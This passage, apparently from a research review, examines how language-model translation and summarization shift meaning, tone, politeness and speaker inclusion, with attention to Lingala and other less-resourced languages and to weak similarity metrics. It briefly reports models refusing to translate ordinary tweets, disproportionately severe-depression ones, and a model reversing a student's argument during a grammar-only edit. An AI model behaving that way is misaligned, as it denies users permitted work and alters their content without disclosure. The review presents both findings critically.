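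text-embedding-3-small could also fail in the opposite way, by giving different Lingala texts a similarity close to 1. Adjovi and colleagues found that another embedding model, XLM-RoBERTa, gave different texts in Hausa a similarity above 0.99, and did the same in Fongbe. They cite 0.5 to 0.7 as a typical range. If text-embedding-3-small did this with Lingala, nearly any Lingala back-translation would score close to 1, and an average of 0.329 would be strong evidence that the outputs weren't in Lingala. The average similarity between random pairs of the Lingala originals would help distinguish the two failures, but the paper doesn't give it.

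Such a baseline is useful even for well-resourced languages. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026), for example, gives a similarity of 0.889 between English texts and their Polish translations, against about 0.30 for random pairs. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) goes further and sets both a floor and a ceiling for each pair of languages. The floor is the average score for unrelated texts and the ceiling is the average for texts with the same meaning. A simple way to place a raw score *s* between them is

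(*s* − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose that unrelated Lingala texts score 0.30 and good Lingala paraphrases score 0.80. A score of 0.329 is then only 6% of the way from the unrelated score to the paraphrase score, and the back-translations are almost unrelated to the originals. If good paraphrases score only 0.35, a score of 0.329 is 58% of the way up, and the main problem is the embedding model. According to the paper, a value partway up the scale may not mean the same thing in two languages, so even an adjusted score would not make Russian and Lingala fully comparable.

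The Russian result needs a baseline too. Litvinova and Zavarzina take the loss of eight of 20 neighbors as a sign that English reorganizes meaning even in a well-resourced language. But the 20th closest text may be only slightly closer than the 30th, so harmless rewording could swap them. All the Russian texts were descriptions or stories by one group of writers, so many of them may have been about equally close to one another.

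Human translators could provide a baseline for harmless variation. *PaliBench* (2026) compares machine translations of Buddhist scriptures with three human ones, then divides the machine translation's distance from the human translations by the typical distance between the human translations. A result below 1 means that the machine translation is within the usual range of human disagreement. Two of the human translators had a similarity of 0.891, which is lower than the Russian 0.922, but raw scores from different studies can't be ranked this way. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026) applied two embedding models to the same 18,785 pairs of idioms and found that the same similarity cutoff kept very different numbers of pairs, although the models largely agreed on which pairs were more similar.

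### Joined lines and missing punctuation

The Russian texts were whole compositions, while each Lingala document was six consecutive lines from a cleaned collection. If adjacent lines came from different web pages, a document might go from a sermon to a football result with no full stop between them. Such a text is hard to translate, and a single embedding would have to represent several topics at once, which would make its nearest neighbors unstable in any language.

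Litvinova and Zavarzina acknowledge that joining lines can mix different kinds of text, but say they ruled this out as a main explanation because scores barely depended on document length and the longest quarter of the Lingala documents did no better. This evidence addresses only length. Every Lingala document consisted of joined lines, so comparing them with each other can't show how joining affected the scores.

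Formatting could also lower the scores. The Lingala originals had no capitals and almost no punctuation, whereas the printed back-translation has both. An embedding model may treat the same text as different when its formatting changes. The Russian texts apparently kept their formatting throughout, so this would affect only Lingala. The researchers also limited the length of the output but don't give the limit. Lingala words probably split into more tokens than Russian ones, so the same limit could have cut off more of the Lingala translations.

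Some of the originals may not have been Lingala. Adjovi and colleagues checked 50 Fongbe lines from another No Language Left Behind collection and found Chinese text, corrupted characters and a lot of religious material. They rated 6% of the lines as severely flawed. The Lingala collection may be cleaner, but a language identifier should check the originals as well as the translations.

### Did Lingala move toward "good"?

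The drift result is the study's only evidence that meaning shifts in a consistent direction. The difference between the two languages was too consistent to be plausibly due to chance (*p* < 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶). But the same change of language in every text would also produce a consistent drift, because it would move all the embeddings in roughly the same direction. Unless that direction is exactly at right angles to the good–bad axis, part of the movement will register as drift.

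The published figures show how small the drift was compared with the whole movement. If both embeddings are scaled to length 1, the distance between them is

√(2 − 2 cos(*e*, *e*′))

The total movement is about 1.16 for the average Lingala text and 0.39 for the average Russian one. A drift of 0.036 is therefore about 3% of the total movement in Lingala, and 0.003 is about 0.8% in Russian. Embeddings from text-embedding-3-small have 1,536 numbers by default, and the cosine between two random directions in a space of that size is typically around 1/√1,536, or 2.6%. A drift like the one in Lingala could easily appear along an axis unrelated to morality.

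The axis is also fragile because it rests on four words. The Lingala words "bosantu" and "mbindo" have religious overtones, and the collection contains religious text. The Russian axis is about honesty and betrayal, so the two drift figures measure movement along different scales. Litvinova and Zavarzina say the axis was only an illustration and recommend richer ones.

More text wouldn't automatically solve the problem, because the directions that represent concepts inside a language model can depend heavily on where the examples come from in a less-resourced language. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) used Hausa and Yoruba text to compare directions based on human translations with those based on native writing, and found a median cosine of only 0.338 between them.

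It is also unclear what a positive drift would mean. Litvinova and Zavarzina describe their example as moving toward a "more neutral" region, but the median Lingala text moved toward the good words. Both descriptions would fit a text that started near the bad end, but the paper doesn't give the starting positions. Litvinova and Dekhnich were more cautious in an earlier editorial, *Revealing Cultural Meaning with Trilingual Embeddings* (2025). They compared individual words in Russian, Lingala and French, and did not claim that their cases showed fully systematic bias.

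### Which checks would settle it

Most of the competing explanations predict different results, and several checks would need only the texts that the researchers already have:

| Possible explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output language | Run a language identifier on all 483 outputs and have a Lingala speaker read a sample | Many outputs aren't Lingala, and the rest score much higher |
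| Weak embedding model | Have Lingala speakers paraphrase some originals, then score the paraphrases | Faithful paraphrases also score low |
| Joined lines | Build Russian documents from six unrelated sentences | Russian scores fall sharply |
| Formatting | Remove capitals and punctuation from the originals and translations in both languages | The gap between the languages shrinks |
| Drift unrelated to morality | Measure drift along hundreds of random axes | Many show as much drift as the good–bad axis |
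| Altered meaning | Have Lingala speakers compare the originals with outputs that are in Lingala | They find frequent changes of meaning |

The study used English as the only intermediate language, so it would take another experiment to show that English in particular is to blame. Translating the same texts through French would be a natural comparison, since French is an official language in both Congos. If translation through French gave equally bad results, the most likely cause would be the model's weak Lingala.

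The round-trip translations still appear to have gone badly wrong, whatever the reason. But output in Spanish would need a different fix from a subtle loss of moral tone, and the study's measurements cannot distinguish between the two.

### A baseline from political manifestos

A second study from 2026, *Is Textual Similarity Invariant under Machine Translation?*, includes one of the checks that the Lingala study lacks. Boratyn, Brzyski and colleagues used more than 2,800 political party platforms in 28 languages, which the European Union's eTranslation service had translated into English. They tested whether paragraphs that were similar in the original language were still similar in English, according to the abstract reprinted in Machine Translation Digest (2026).

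Like neighbor overlap, this method measures relationships between texts. It never compares a Hungarian embedding directly with an English one, so a change of language doesn't automatically count as a change of meaning. To decide how much change was too much, the researchers used the disagreement between embedding models on the untranslated text.

As a simplified example, suppose two embedding models each score the similarity of every pair of Hungarian paragraphs, and their scores have a correlation of 0.80. If the scores before and after translation have a correlation of 0.85, translation has changed the scores less than switching embedding models would. If that correlation is only 0.60, translation has probably distorted something. The researchers treated a language as safe only when the evidence ruled out a change larger than the difference between embedding models, and left it unresolved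 when the evidence was too weak to decide.

Ten languages passed and four showed detectable distortion, so the other 14 are presumably unresolved. The headline of PulseAugur's AI-written summary, *Study finds machine translation distorts textual similarity in political manifestos*, describes only the four with detectable distortion.

The same baseline would be easy to add to the Lingala study. A second embedding model could list the 20 nearest neighbors of each original Lingala text, without any translation. If the two models shared only about three of the 20 neighbors, the drop to three after a round trip would not be evidence about the effect of translation. If they shared 12, disagreement between embedding models would not be enough to explain the drop. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* ran a similar check, rescoring all 448,500 of its texts with two more embedding models and a measure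 that counts only shared four-character strings. That measure would also have revealed any Spanish in the Lingala round trips.

The baseline is most likely to be too lenient for less-resourced languages. When embedding models represent a language poorly, their measurements of the original text differ more, which raises the amount of change that counts as acceptable. A bad translation from Lingala could therefore pass or remain unresolved. The manifesto study also used languages from countries with established party systems, and most of those languages have plenty of text.

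The method also can't detect every directional shift. If a translation system made every party's platform milder by the same amount, the similarities between the platforms might barely change, and the language would pass the test.

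## Whether translation shifts sentiment, values and framing

Finding a lean that the manifesto test would miss requires comparing each translation with its source and recording which way the tone moved. Researchers have tried this for sentiment (how positive or negative a text is), politeness and other aspects of tone. Most started with English texts, and their results are mixed.

### Counting milder and stronger changes

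Suppose graders compare 100 translated texts with their sources and find that 18 changed in tone. Of these, 14 became milder and four became stronger. A sign test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each change were equally likely to go either way, like 18 tosses of a fair coin. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible sequences of tosses, and 4,048 of them have four heads or fewer. A lean toward stronger wording would have been just as notable, so the test doubles that number:

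*p* = 2 × 4,048 / 262,144 ≈ 0.03

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 3% of the time, which suggests a directional shift. A split of nine and nine would have meant the same number of errors but no sign of a directional shift. The 82 unchanged texts affect the error rate but not the test.

The result is fragile because only 18 texts changed. If one of the 14 milder texts had become stronger, the split would be 13 to 5 and *p* would rise to about 0.10. Even with the 14 to 4 split, the true share of changes toward milder wording could plausibly be from 52% to 94%. Testing many languages can also produce false alarms. If researchers ran this test on 20 languages, each with 18 changed texts and no real tendency toward milder or stronger wording, there would be a 47% chance that at least one language showed a split this uneven.

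An even split can also hide a pattern. If nine rude messages became politer and nine polite ones became ruder, a test of "politer" against "ruder" would find no difference, although all 18 moved toward neutral. Researchers who suspect this flattening should count moves toward and away from neutral. They should also have someone grade the originals twice, because some texts get an extreme grade by mistake and will look milder the second time even without translation.

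### Label drift in Bengali and Greek

Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation*, translated English texts into Bengali and Greek and checked whether the translations kept the originals' labels. They used two sets of about 1,150 tweets on subjects they considered culturally sensitive, one labelled for four levels of depression and the other for types of irony. For a culturally neutral comparison, they used 600 Amazon reviews, which they sorted by star rating into negative, neutral and positive.

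The six translation systems were Google Translate, Meta's NLLB, GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama-3.3 and DeepSeek V3. Three language models then labeled each translation, and the majority decided. Native speakers settled the cases without a majority and checked a tenth of the tweets. The table shows the percentage of texts that kept their original label, from the worst system to the best:

| Original label | Bengali | Greek |
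|---|---|---|
| Not depressed | 44–56 | 40–57 |
| Mildly depressed | 47–59 | 48–57 |
| Moderately depressed | 54–62 | 55–62 |
| Severely depressed | 83–88 | 78–89 |
| Not ironic | 30–62 | 32–64 |
| Irony by clash (saying the opposite of what is meant) | 47–82 | 58–78 |
| Situational irony | 21–31 | 21–33 |
| Other irony | 1–3 | 3–4 |
| Negative review | 91–92 | 93–96 |
| Neutral review | 45–48 | 40–47 |
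| Positive review | 90–92 | 90–92 |

Kabir and colleagues conclude that translation makes depression look more severe, mainly because mild and moderate tweets kept their labels much less often than severe ones. Those figures alone don't show a direction, since a mild tweet can move either way. The ends of the scale are more informative because tweets there can move only one way. Each level had about 288 tweets. In Google Translate's Bengali, about 160 of the "not depressed" tweets changed to a more severe label and about 44 of the severe tweets changed to a milder one, a difference far too large to be chance.

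However, people labeled the English tweets, while language models labeled the translations. If the models' labels tend to indicate more depression than people's labels do, the same skew would appear without any translation. Having the models label the English originals too would have measured this, but the paper doesn't describe doing so.

Some results suggest the labeling models strongly affected the scores. Translated texts kept the label "other irony" at most 4% of the time, while random choice among the four labels would have kept it about 25% of the time, so the labeling models must have hardly ever used that category. For negative reviews in Bengali, all six translation systems scored within about one percentage point of each other, even though one of them, NLLB, is small and older. If bad translation had caused most of the changes, the weaker systems should have scored lower.

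The irony results do show an effect of translation. In Bengali, only 30% of the non-ironic tweets kept their label when Google Translate translated them, compared with 62% when Llama-3.3 did. The same models labeled both sets, so the difference must come from the translations.

*Myanmar XNLI* (2025) shows how much disagreement over labels can be mistaken for a change in meaning. Its developers took an English test of whether one sentence follows from another and translated it into Burmese. Four bilingual annotators then relabeled samples in both languages. On the English samples, they matched the original labels only 71% of the time on average. Without this check, a study would have attributed the other 29% to translation, even though the disagreement was already present in English. The developers concluded that translation itself caused a small additional change.

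### Does culture explain the drift?

Kabir and colleagues chose Greek as culturally close to the English-speaking world and Bengali as distant, based on a map that places countries by surveys of their values. Closeness made no significant difference for depression, but Greek did somewhat better for irony. Irony by clash kept its label 4.5 percentage points more often in Greek than in Bengali, and "other irony" 1.5 points more often. In their abstract, they call cultural similarity "a crucial determinant", which is too strong for gaps of this size in one of two sensitive subjects. Comparing only two languages also can't separate the effect of culture from that of other differences. The systems may translate Greek better, or the labeling models may classify it more accurately.

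The contrast between sensitive and neutral subjects is also less clear than it looks. Positive and negative reviews kept their labels about 90% of the time, but severely depressed tweets kept theirs almost as often, and neutral reviews kept theirs no more often than mildly depressed tweets. Labels in the middle of a scale may be hard to recover whatever the subject, since a three-star review can read as a complaint even in English.

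The researchers also tested whether a model's cultural knowledge helps by asking the four language models to translate from the perspective of a married, well-educated man from the target country. Overall, this "cultural" prompt preserved labels very slightly worse than a plain request. Correlation with the original labels was only 0.0085 lower, mainly because of Greek. Native speakers noticed that some wording became stronger and some milder. For example, "I feel uneasy" became "this is driving me crazy", while "suicide" became "dark thoughts".

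The detailed figures are clearer evidence of softening. In all eight combinations of model and language, fewer severe tweets kept their label under the cultural prompt than under the other prompt. The share that kept it fell by four percentage points on average, and by more than seven in both languages for GPT-4.1 Mini. A severe tweet that changes label can only move to a milder one, and the same models did the labeling for both prompts, so a consistent labeling bias can't explain the fall. The eight results are not independent because they share the same tweets, but they are the study's best evidence of a shift in one direction.

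Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 also refused to translate some texts, mostly ones with sexual content, aggression, gore or drugs. About 60% of the refused tweets in the depression set came from the severe category, which made up a quarter of the set. A health service that relied on such translations would lose a disproportionate number of its most worrying messages.

### Politeness moves toward neutral

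Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, tested whether translation flattens politeness, intimacy and formality. They trained a separate model for each language to score text from 0 to 1, using examples that native speakers had graded. They then scored translations of English messages between Wikipedia editors and compared these scores with those of messages that people had written in the target language.

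The translations varied less. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, was lower in all three languages:

| Language | Written by native speakers | Translated from English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Japanese | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Chinese | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Native speakers wrote some very polite and very rude messages, but such messages rarely appeared in the translations. A test of whether translations are politer or ruder would probably miss this pattern.

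Some of the flattening may come from the scoring. A model trained to predict scores tends to give middling ones to text unlike its training data, and translated text may be unlike it. The typical error of the politeness scorers was about 0.16, not much less than the whole spread of the native messages. The comparison also uses different sets of messages, so English-speaking editors may have written fewer extreme ones.

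Havaldar and colleagues measured the correlation between the politeness of translations and that of their sources. The average was 0.53 with a plain request to translate, 0.60 when the model was asked to preserve the style, and 0.70 when it was given five suitable examples by native speakers. In Japanese, the figures were 0.39, 0.55 and 0.70. The scorers were the same each time, so the plain translations had lost politeness that the model could have kept.

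None of these languages is less-resourced, and the models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are several generations old. These results don't cover languages such as Javanese, where the problem could be worse because speakers use distinct vocabularies for different levels of respect.

### Moral words and insults

Research on moral language often uses five themes: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Sanctity covers purity and defilement, so it overlaps with religious language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) translated an English dictionary of words tied to these themes into five languages and back, then compared the embeddings of the original and back-translated entries. The average similarity was 0.81 for Hindi, 0.78 for Russian, 0.76 for Spanish, 0.74 for Chinese and 0.68 for Arabic.

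These scores don't follow the amount of data, since Hindi has much less text online than Spanish. They also come from word stems translated without a surrounding sentence, so the system had no context for choosing the right sense. The scores don't measure whether the words became milder or stronger. The Lingala embeddings did shift in a particular direction, toward "good" words, but neither result comes from a speaker comparing two texts.

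*Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* concluded that moral meaning survived when a language model translated social media posts from English into Polish. The study compared embeddings and also used a language model as a judge. The translator had whole sentences to work with, which may partly explain why the outcome was better than for single dictionary words. Polish also has far more text available than most languages.

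*Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) is unusual because it translates from a less-resourced variety. Singlish is the everyday English-based speech of Singapore, with words from Chinese languages, Malay and Tamil. The researchers wanted insults to remain insulting in Chinese, Malay and Tamil, because a moderator who reads only a softened translation may not recognize abuse. When people helped choose the examples given to the model, its translations kept more of the harmful language while preserving the overall meaning. As with politeness, an improvement from better prompting means the target language could express what the plain translation lost.

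Translation can also make insults stronger. Kabir and colleagues describe a tweet that used "bitch" playfully. The literal Bengali translation was highly offensive, and GPT-4.1 Mini's literal Greek translation was more vulgar than the original. With the cultural prompt, the Greek translation used the ordinary word for "woman", which removed both the insult and the playfulness. Combining the results from the two prompts might show no overall shift toward stronger or weaker language, even though each prompt had a consistent effect.

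### Political speech

In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon (2025) tested whether the quality of a translation depends on the speaker's party. They used 23,386 sentences from speeches in the European Parliament, each available in 21 languages, and had five open models translate them in all 420 directions. For each direction, they ranked eight political groups by an automatic quality score, giving the worst group 0 points and the best 7. If party made no difference, every group would average 3.5.

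On COMET, a translation-quality score, Llama-3.1-70B averaged 5.8 points for the main center-right group, 5.5 for the main center-left group, 2.4 for members who belonged to no group, and 0.3 for the far left. The other models gave similar results. The models therefore translated the mainstream groups best, with no simple lean to the left or right.

The rankings exaggerate the size of the gap, because a group gets 0 points whether it is slightly worse or much worse than the others. In one set of translations into English, for example, the center-left scored 41.6 and the far left 39.8 on a measure of word overlap. The results also depend on which score is used, as the Greens did badly on COMET but about average on word overlap. Topic explained some of the results, but party also had an effect of its own.

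A quality gap doesn't show that translation shifts meaning in a particular direction, since a worse translation could make a speech milder or more extreme. But if the gap arises because outsider parties use rarer phrases and the model tends to choose common wording, translation would consistently make those parties sound more like the others. Lerner and Yvon didn't test for this, and they call for human graders to confirm their results before anyone acts on them.

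*We're Cooked!* (Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov, 2026) reviews two studies that do report changes in political wording. Levit and colleagues (2025) found that translations from Hebrew into English leaned left and translations from English into Hebrew leaned right, but not in every model. Smirnov (2026) found that a controversial document from a civil society group could come out sounding more or less legitimate depending on whether the source language was Russian or Ukrainian. Both findings are closer to a shift in framing than anything in the parliamentary study, although Smirnov's concerns a single document.

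Gorovaia and colleagues asked eight models to translate a recipe into the language of "the enemy", "the aggressor", "the coloniser" or "the neighbour", without naming a language. The models often picked one anyway. For example, all eight picked Russian when the request was in Ukrainian or Georgian, and Arabic when it was in Hebrew. One charged word in an instruction can bring out political assumptions in an ordinary task. But few people would make such a request, and the experiment measured which language the models chose, not whether the recipe changed.

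### Models also change English

A shift in a translated text need not come from translation. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline in which three models revised English essays in English. Students had written the 86 essays, all about self-driving cars, in 2021, before ChatGPT. Some prompts asked only for grammar corrections.

Even these grammar edits changed meaning. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku's edit changed the first phrase to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. It also dropped "perhaps" and added that America should wait until it can introduce the cars efficiently.

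The models' edits moved the essays' embeddings further than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in one direction. All the texts were in English, so a change of language can't explain this, but a shared change in style could. The models also had an expert's comments on each essay, some of them about its content, which made the request to correct only the grammar less clear. The comments can't explain everything, because emotional wording changed even more without them.

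In general revisions, the models used 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones, which doesn't look like flattening. The students' own revisions changed each category by less than about 5%. The models also cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, which made the essays less personal, so a text can contain more emotional words and still sound more detached.

In an experiment from the same paper, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o mini. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users of the model than among people without it. This is a relative increase, so a share of 20% would become about 34%. But participants chose how much to use the model, and those with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write, in which case the model didn't make them neutral. Comparing all 55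 with the other 45 would have avoided this problem.

Other evidence from English suggests the opposite. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) had a model write an argument from one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The same model then read the argument, without the original instruction, and tried to identify the position. Across 112 debate topics, none of nine models identified the right position more than 70% of the time with ordinary prompts.

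The most common error was to make moderate positions extreme. GPT-5.4 recovered "agree strongly" 99.6% of the time but plain "agree" only 14.7% of the time. The best setup, in which GPT-5.4 reasoned and checked its own work, raised its overall recovery rate from 59% to 77.5%. The errors may be partly because a paragraph arguing for one side naturally reads as strong support. In a small comparison with human readers, the model seemed to introduce errors both when writing the argument and when reading it.

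The direction in which models shift a text depends on the task and isn't always toward neutral, so it has to be measured separately for translation. A useful control would be to have the model rewrite each source text in its original language. If the model softens Swahili complaints as much when rewriting them in Swahili as when translating them into English, translation is not the cause of the softening.

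### How much of the shift comes from the language?

Some changes in tone come from the languages themselves, as when relaxed English sounds rude in a literal Japanese translation. Slator's *Do Translation Equivalents Really Mean the Same Thing?* reports on a 2020 study that found words and their translations match more closely in meaning when the speakers' cultures are similar. Any translator, human or machine, has to deal with these differences.

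Human translations of the same texts can help to separate the two causes. In the example, the machine made 14 of 100 texts milder and four stronger, a net lean of ten toward milder. If professional translators made nine of the same texts milder and four stronger, their net lean would be five. About half of the machine's lean would then be due to the language or the conventions of professional translation, and the other half to the model.

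Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025), in *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, compared official English translations of the Russian president's press conferences at G8 and G20 summits from 2000 to 2015 with Google Translate's versions. The Russian speakers used fewer emotional words than is normal in Russian, but both English versions used about as many as is normal in English. The human translators and Google Translate had therefore both moved the text toward what English readers expect.

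The human translators used a wider range of words than the Russian originals, and the machine used a narrower one. In three Russian novels, the clearest difference was in words that express belief or certainty. If a translation uses one common English word for several degrees of doubt, a witness may sound more or less sure than they were, even if no individual sentence is wrong.

The study is small, with about 12,000 Russian words from the summits, and one of its printed totals for the novels is higher than the figures it adds up. It also measured sentiment by counting words from lists, so it would miss sarcasm and treat "not good" as positive. Still, its main result is a reason not to blame a model for every shift in sentiment.

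The prompting experiments give a minimum for how much of the loss comes from the model rather than the language. When a better prompt restores politeness in Japanese or insults in Tamil, the language can't have caused their loss. The rest of the loss could come from either source. Neither experiment includes a professional translator's score on the same test, so the model's full share remains unknown. For less-resourced languages, even the minimum is mostly unknown.

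### Stable labels in a humanitarian study

The most encouraging result for less-resourced languages comes from Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP*. They asked six models whether texts mentioned human rights violations, giving the instructions in several languages, including Lingala and Burmese. The texts were 1,000 Telegram posts in Russian and Ukrainian about the war in Ukraine and a set of news reports in English.

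F1 combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. With instructions in Lingala and Burmese, Claude Sonnet 4 had an F1 of 0.83, Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.80 and DeepSeek-V3 0.78, about the same as in other languages. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B scored below 0.60 and raised many false alarms.

Nemkova and colleagues attribute the difference to alignment, meaning further training to follow instructions and behave as people want, and say that size is not the main factor. Their data can't separate the effects of alignment and size, because the unstable models were also the small ones. Whatever the cause, an organization whose staff write instructions in Lingala could expect about the same accuracy from the stronger models as one whose staff write in English.

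But the study didn't test translation. Professional translators prepared the instructions, and the posts and reports stayed in Russian, Ukrainian or English, so no model had to understand or translate testimony in Lingala.

A model's individual labels can also change while its score stays the same. Suppose a model catches 350 of 500 violations when the instructions are in English and 350 when they are in Lingala. Its score could be identical, yet the two groups might have only 200 cases in common. The researchers used McNemar's test, which works like the sign test above, to check whether the labels that changed between two languages went more often from "yes" to "no" or from "no" to "yes". DeepSeek's labels leaned in one direction in every comparison with English, and Claude's did in 83% of comparisons. For Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini, the figure was 33%. The researchers consider these differences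 too small to matter in practice.

A model can be consistent across languages and still be wrong, as it would be if it answered "no" to everything. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini missed about 28% to 35% of violations, and GPT-4.1 Mini missed about 45%.

Even a correct and stable label would reveal little about a translation, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. "Soldiers shot three villagers at the well" and "Three villagers were shot at the well" should both get a "yes", but the second omits who shot them. A translation could also drop the place, weaken the witness's certainty or change the tone without affecting the label.

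Softer wording could eventually change the label as well. The models agreed most reliably on posts that described harm openly, such as one about a family soldiers had tortured and burned. They tended to miss posts that only implied harm, such as one saying a missile had also hit the Zaporizhzhia region. A translation that turned an open description of harm into an implied one could cause a monitoring system to overlook a real violation, even if the system treated every language alike.

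## What summaries omit or reframe across languages

A summary can weaken an account of violence by softening the wording or by leaving the violence out. When a point is missing, the model may have skipped it, mistranslated it, or translated it so badly that it no longer looked important. Which of these errors can happen depends partly on whether the system translates or summarizes first.

### Three routes to an English summary

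An aid worker who reads only English wants a two-sentence summary of an invented Indonesian news report about a village with a polluted well. In the report, Ibu Sari, the head of the local clinic, tells residents that "kami" will pay for a water test and that she will announce the results on Friday. "Kami" is the "we" that excludes the listener, so the clinic will pay, not the residents. "Ibu" is a title for a woman.

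The system could translate the whole report and then summarize the English. The promise becomes "We will pay for a water test", and the summarizing step, which uses only the English, might report that the whole village is paying. A badly translated sentence may also seem irrelevant in English and be left out of the summary.

Alternatively, the system could summarize the report in Indonesian and then translate the summary. "Kami" is still in the text when the summary is made. But the Indonesian summary might say only that the head of the clinic promised a test and that "dia" will announce the results. Without the title "Ibu", the gender-neutral "dia" may become "he" in English. This route also depends on how well the model summarizes in Indonesian, and for a less-resourced language that step would probably be the weakest.

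Most chatbot users use a third method, asking directly for an English summary of the Indonesian text. The model has the whole original available as it writes, so it can use both "kami" and "Ibu". However, this method produces no intermediate text to show whether an error came from misreading the report or from leaving something out. Translating first produces a full English version that the aid worker can compare with the summary, while a resident who knows no English can compare the Indonesian summary with the report if the summarizing is done first.

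Translating before summarizing makes most sense when a model summarizes English much better than it summarizes the source language. Suppose a model keeps an important point 90% of the time when translating, 85% of the time when summarizing English, and 70% of the time when summarizing the source language. If the steps are independent, translating first keeps the point 0.90 × 0.85, or about 77% of the time, and summarizing first keeps it 0.70 × 0.90, or 63% of the time. If the model summarized both languages equally well, the order would make no difference.

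### Going through English in 13 languages

In *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages*, Palen-Michel and Lignos (2025) compared direct summaries of news articles with summaries produced through English. For the second method, models translated each article into English, summarized it in two sentences, and translated the summary back into the article's language. The 13 languages were Amharic, Armenian, Burmese, Georgian, Haitian Creole, Khmer, Kurmanji Kurdish, Lao, Macedonian, Pashto, Shona, Somali and Sorani Kurdish.

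They scored each summary against the short description that came with the article. ROUGE-L measures how much wording the two share in the same order, and BERTScore compares the embeddings of their words. The table averages the scores across the 13 languages for the two models that tried both procedures:

| Model and procedure | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, direct | 16.1 | 84.9 |
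| Gemma 3 27B, through English | 13.1 | 84.6 |
| Aya Expanse 32B, direct | 19.7 | 85.7 |
| Aya Expanse 32B, through English | 10.6 | 82.4 |

Going through English lowered both models' average scores, Aya's much more than Gemma's. Gemma's BERTScore hardly changed, and rose in Lao and Burmese, so much of the drop in its ROUGE-L score may reflect different wording rather than lost content. Aya's ROUGE-L score fell from 13.0 to 3.5 in Khmer and from 23.9 to 8.1 in Burmese. One likely reason is that a direct summary can reuse phrases from the article, while the return translation has to produce every Khmer or Burmese phrase from English.

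A reader who wants the summary in English doesn't need that last step. The results are therefore a reason to avoid going through English when the summary should be in Khmer, but they are little evidence about the aid worker's choice. Palen-Michel and Lignos also didn't test summarizing first and translating afterwards.

The best ROUGE-L scores came from mT5, an older and much smaller Google model that the researchers had trained further on news summaries in many languages. It scored 31.3 in Khmer and 34.7 in Sorani Kurdish, while the best direct summaries from the three larger models scored 15.0 and 21.9. But mT5's training data came from the same collections of articles and descriptions as the test, so it may have learned the style of the descriptions. Matching that style raises the overlap in wording without making a summary more faithful.

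Smaller chatbot models often failed more obviously, by answering in English. On average, about three-quarters of the text that Mixtral 8x7B produced for Georgian and Khmer articles was English. For Llama 3 8B the figures were 45% and 38% respectively, while Aya-101 stayed below 2% in every language. Some of these answers apologized or asked for an article that the model already had. Others were plausible summaries that an English-speaking developer might accept, though a Georgian reader could not use them. The larger models mostly wrote in the right language but added comments in English, which the researchers removed before scoring.

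No speaker of these languages judged the summaries, because the researchers couldn't afford it. A summary with a ROUGE-L score of 16 could be a good one worded differently from the reference summary, or it could leave out the main event. The researchers have promised to release all the summaries so that speakers can check them.

### Measuring who gets into a debate summary

A summary of a debate can leave out speakers as well as facts. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) tested whether who gets left out depends on the language they speak. They used 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates in 2005 and 2006, a period for which both the original speeches and official English translations are available.

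Five models wrote English summaries of every debate, working from both the official translations and the original speeches in many languages. Using the official translations corresponds to translating and then summarizing, with human translators, while using the original speeches is direct summarization. With four summarization methods, the models produced 2,000 summaries.

To measure inclusion, the researchers gave each summary to another model, Qwen3, and asked it to reconstruct what a named speaker had said. They then compared the reconstruction with the original speech using BERTScore. A speaker missing from the summary scores 0, and one whose views are attributed to someone else should also score low.

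An invented debate about spending on doughnuts illustrates the reason for this. A summary that swapped the positions of a supporter and an opponent got an ordinary whole-text BERTScore of 0.72, higher than the 0.62 for a harmless paraphrase. Scoring each speaker separately gave the swapped version 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.56. This ranks them correctly, but the gap is small for an error that reverses what two people said.

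Qwen3's reconstructions seem reliable. Three people checked 30 of them and rated 96% accurate, and three other models gave similar scores when they did the same job. But these checks don't show that BERTScore is equally accurate for every language in the Parliament.

### The middle of the debate

When a person spoke mattered more than which language they used. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's scores, where *μ* is the predicted score and *x* runs from 0 for the first speaker to 1 for the last. For Claude Sonnet 4, the curve is

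ln(*μ* / (1 − *μ*)) = −0.174 − 4.410*x* + 3.311*x*²

At *x* = 0.5, the right-hand side is −1.55, which gives a score of 0.17. The first speaker gets 0.46. The table applies the same calculation to all five models. Its last column uses hierarchical summarization, in which the model summarizes each speech separately before combining the results:

| Model | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker | Middle speaker, hierarchical |
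|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
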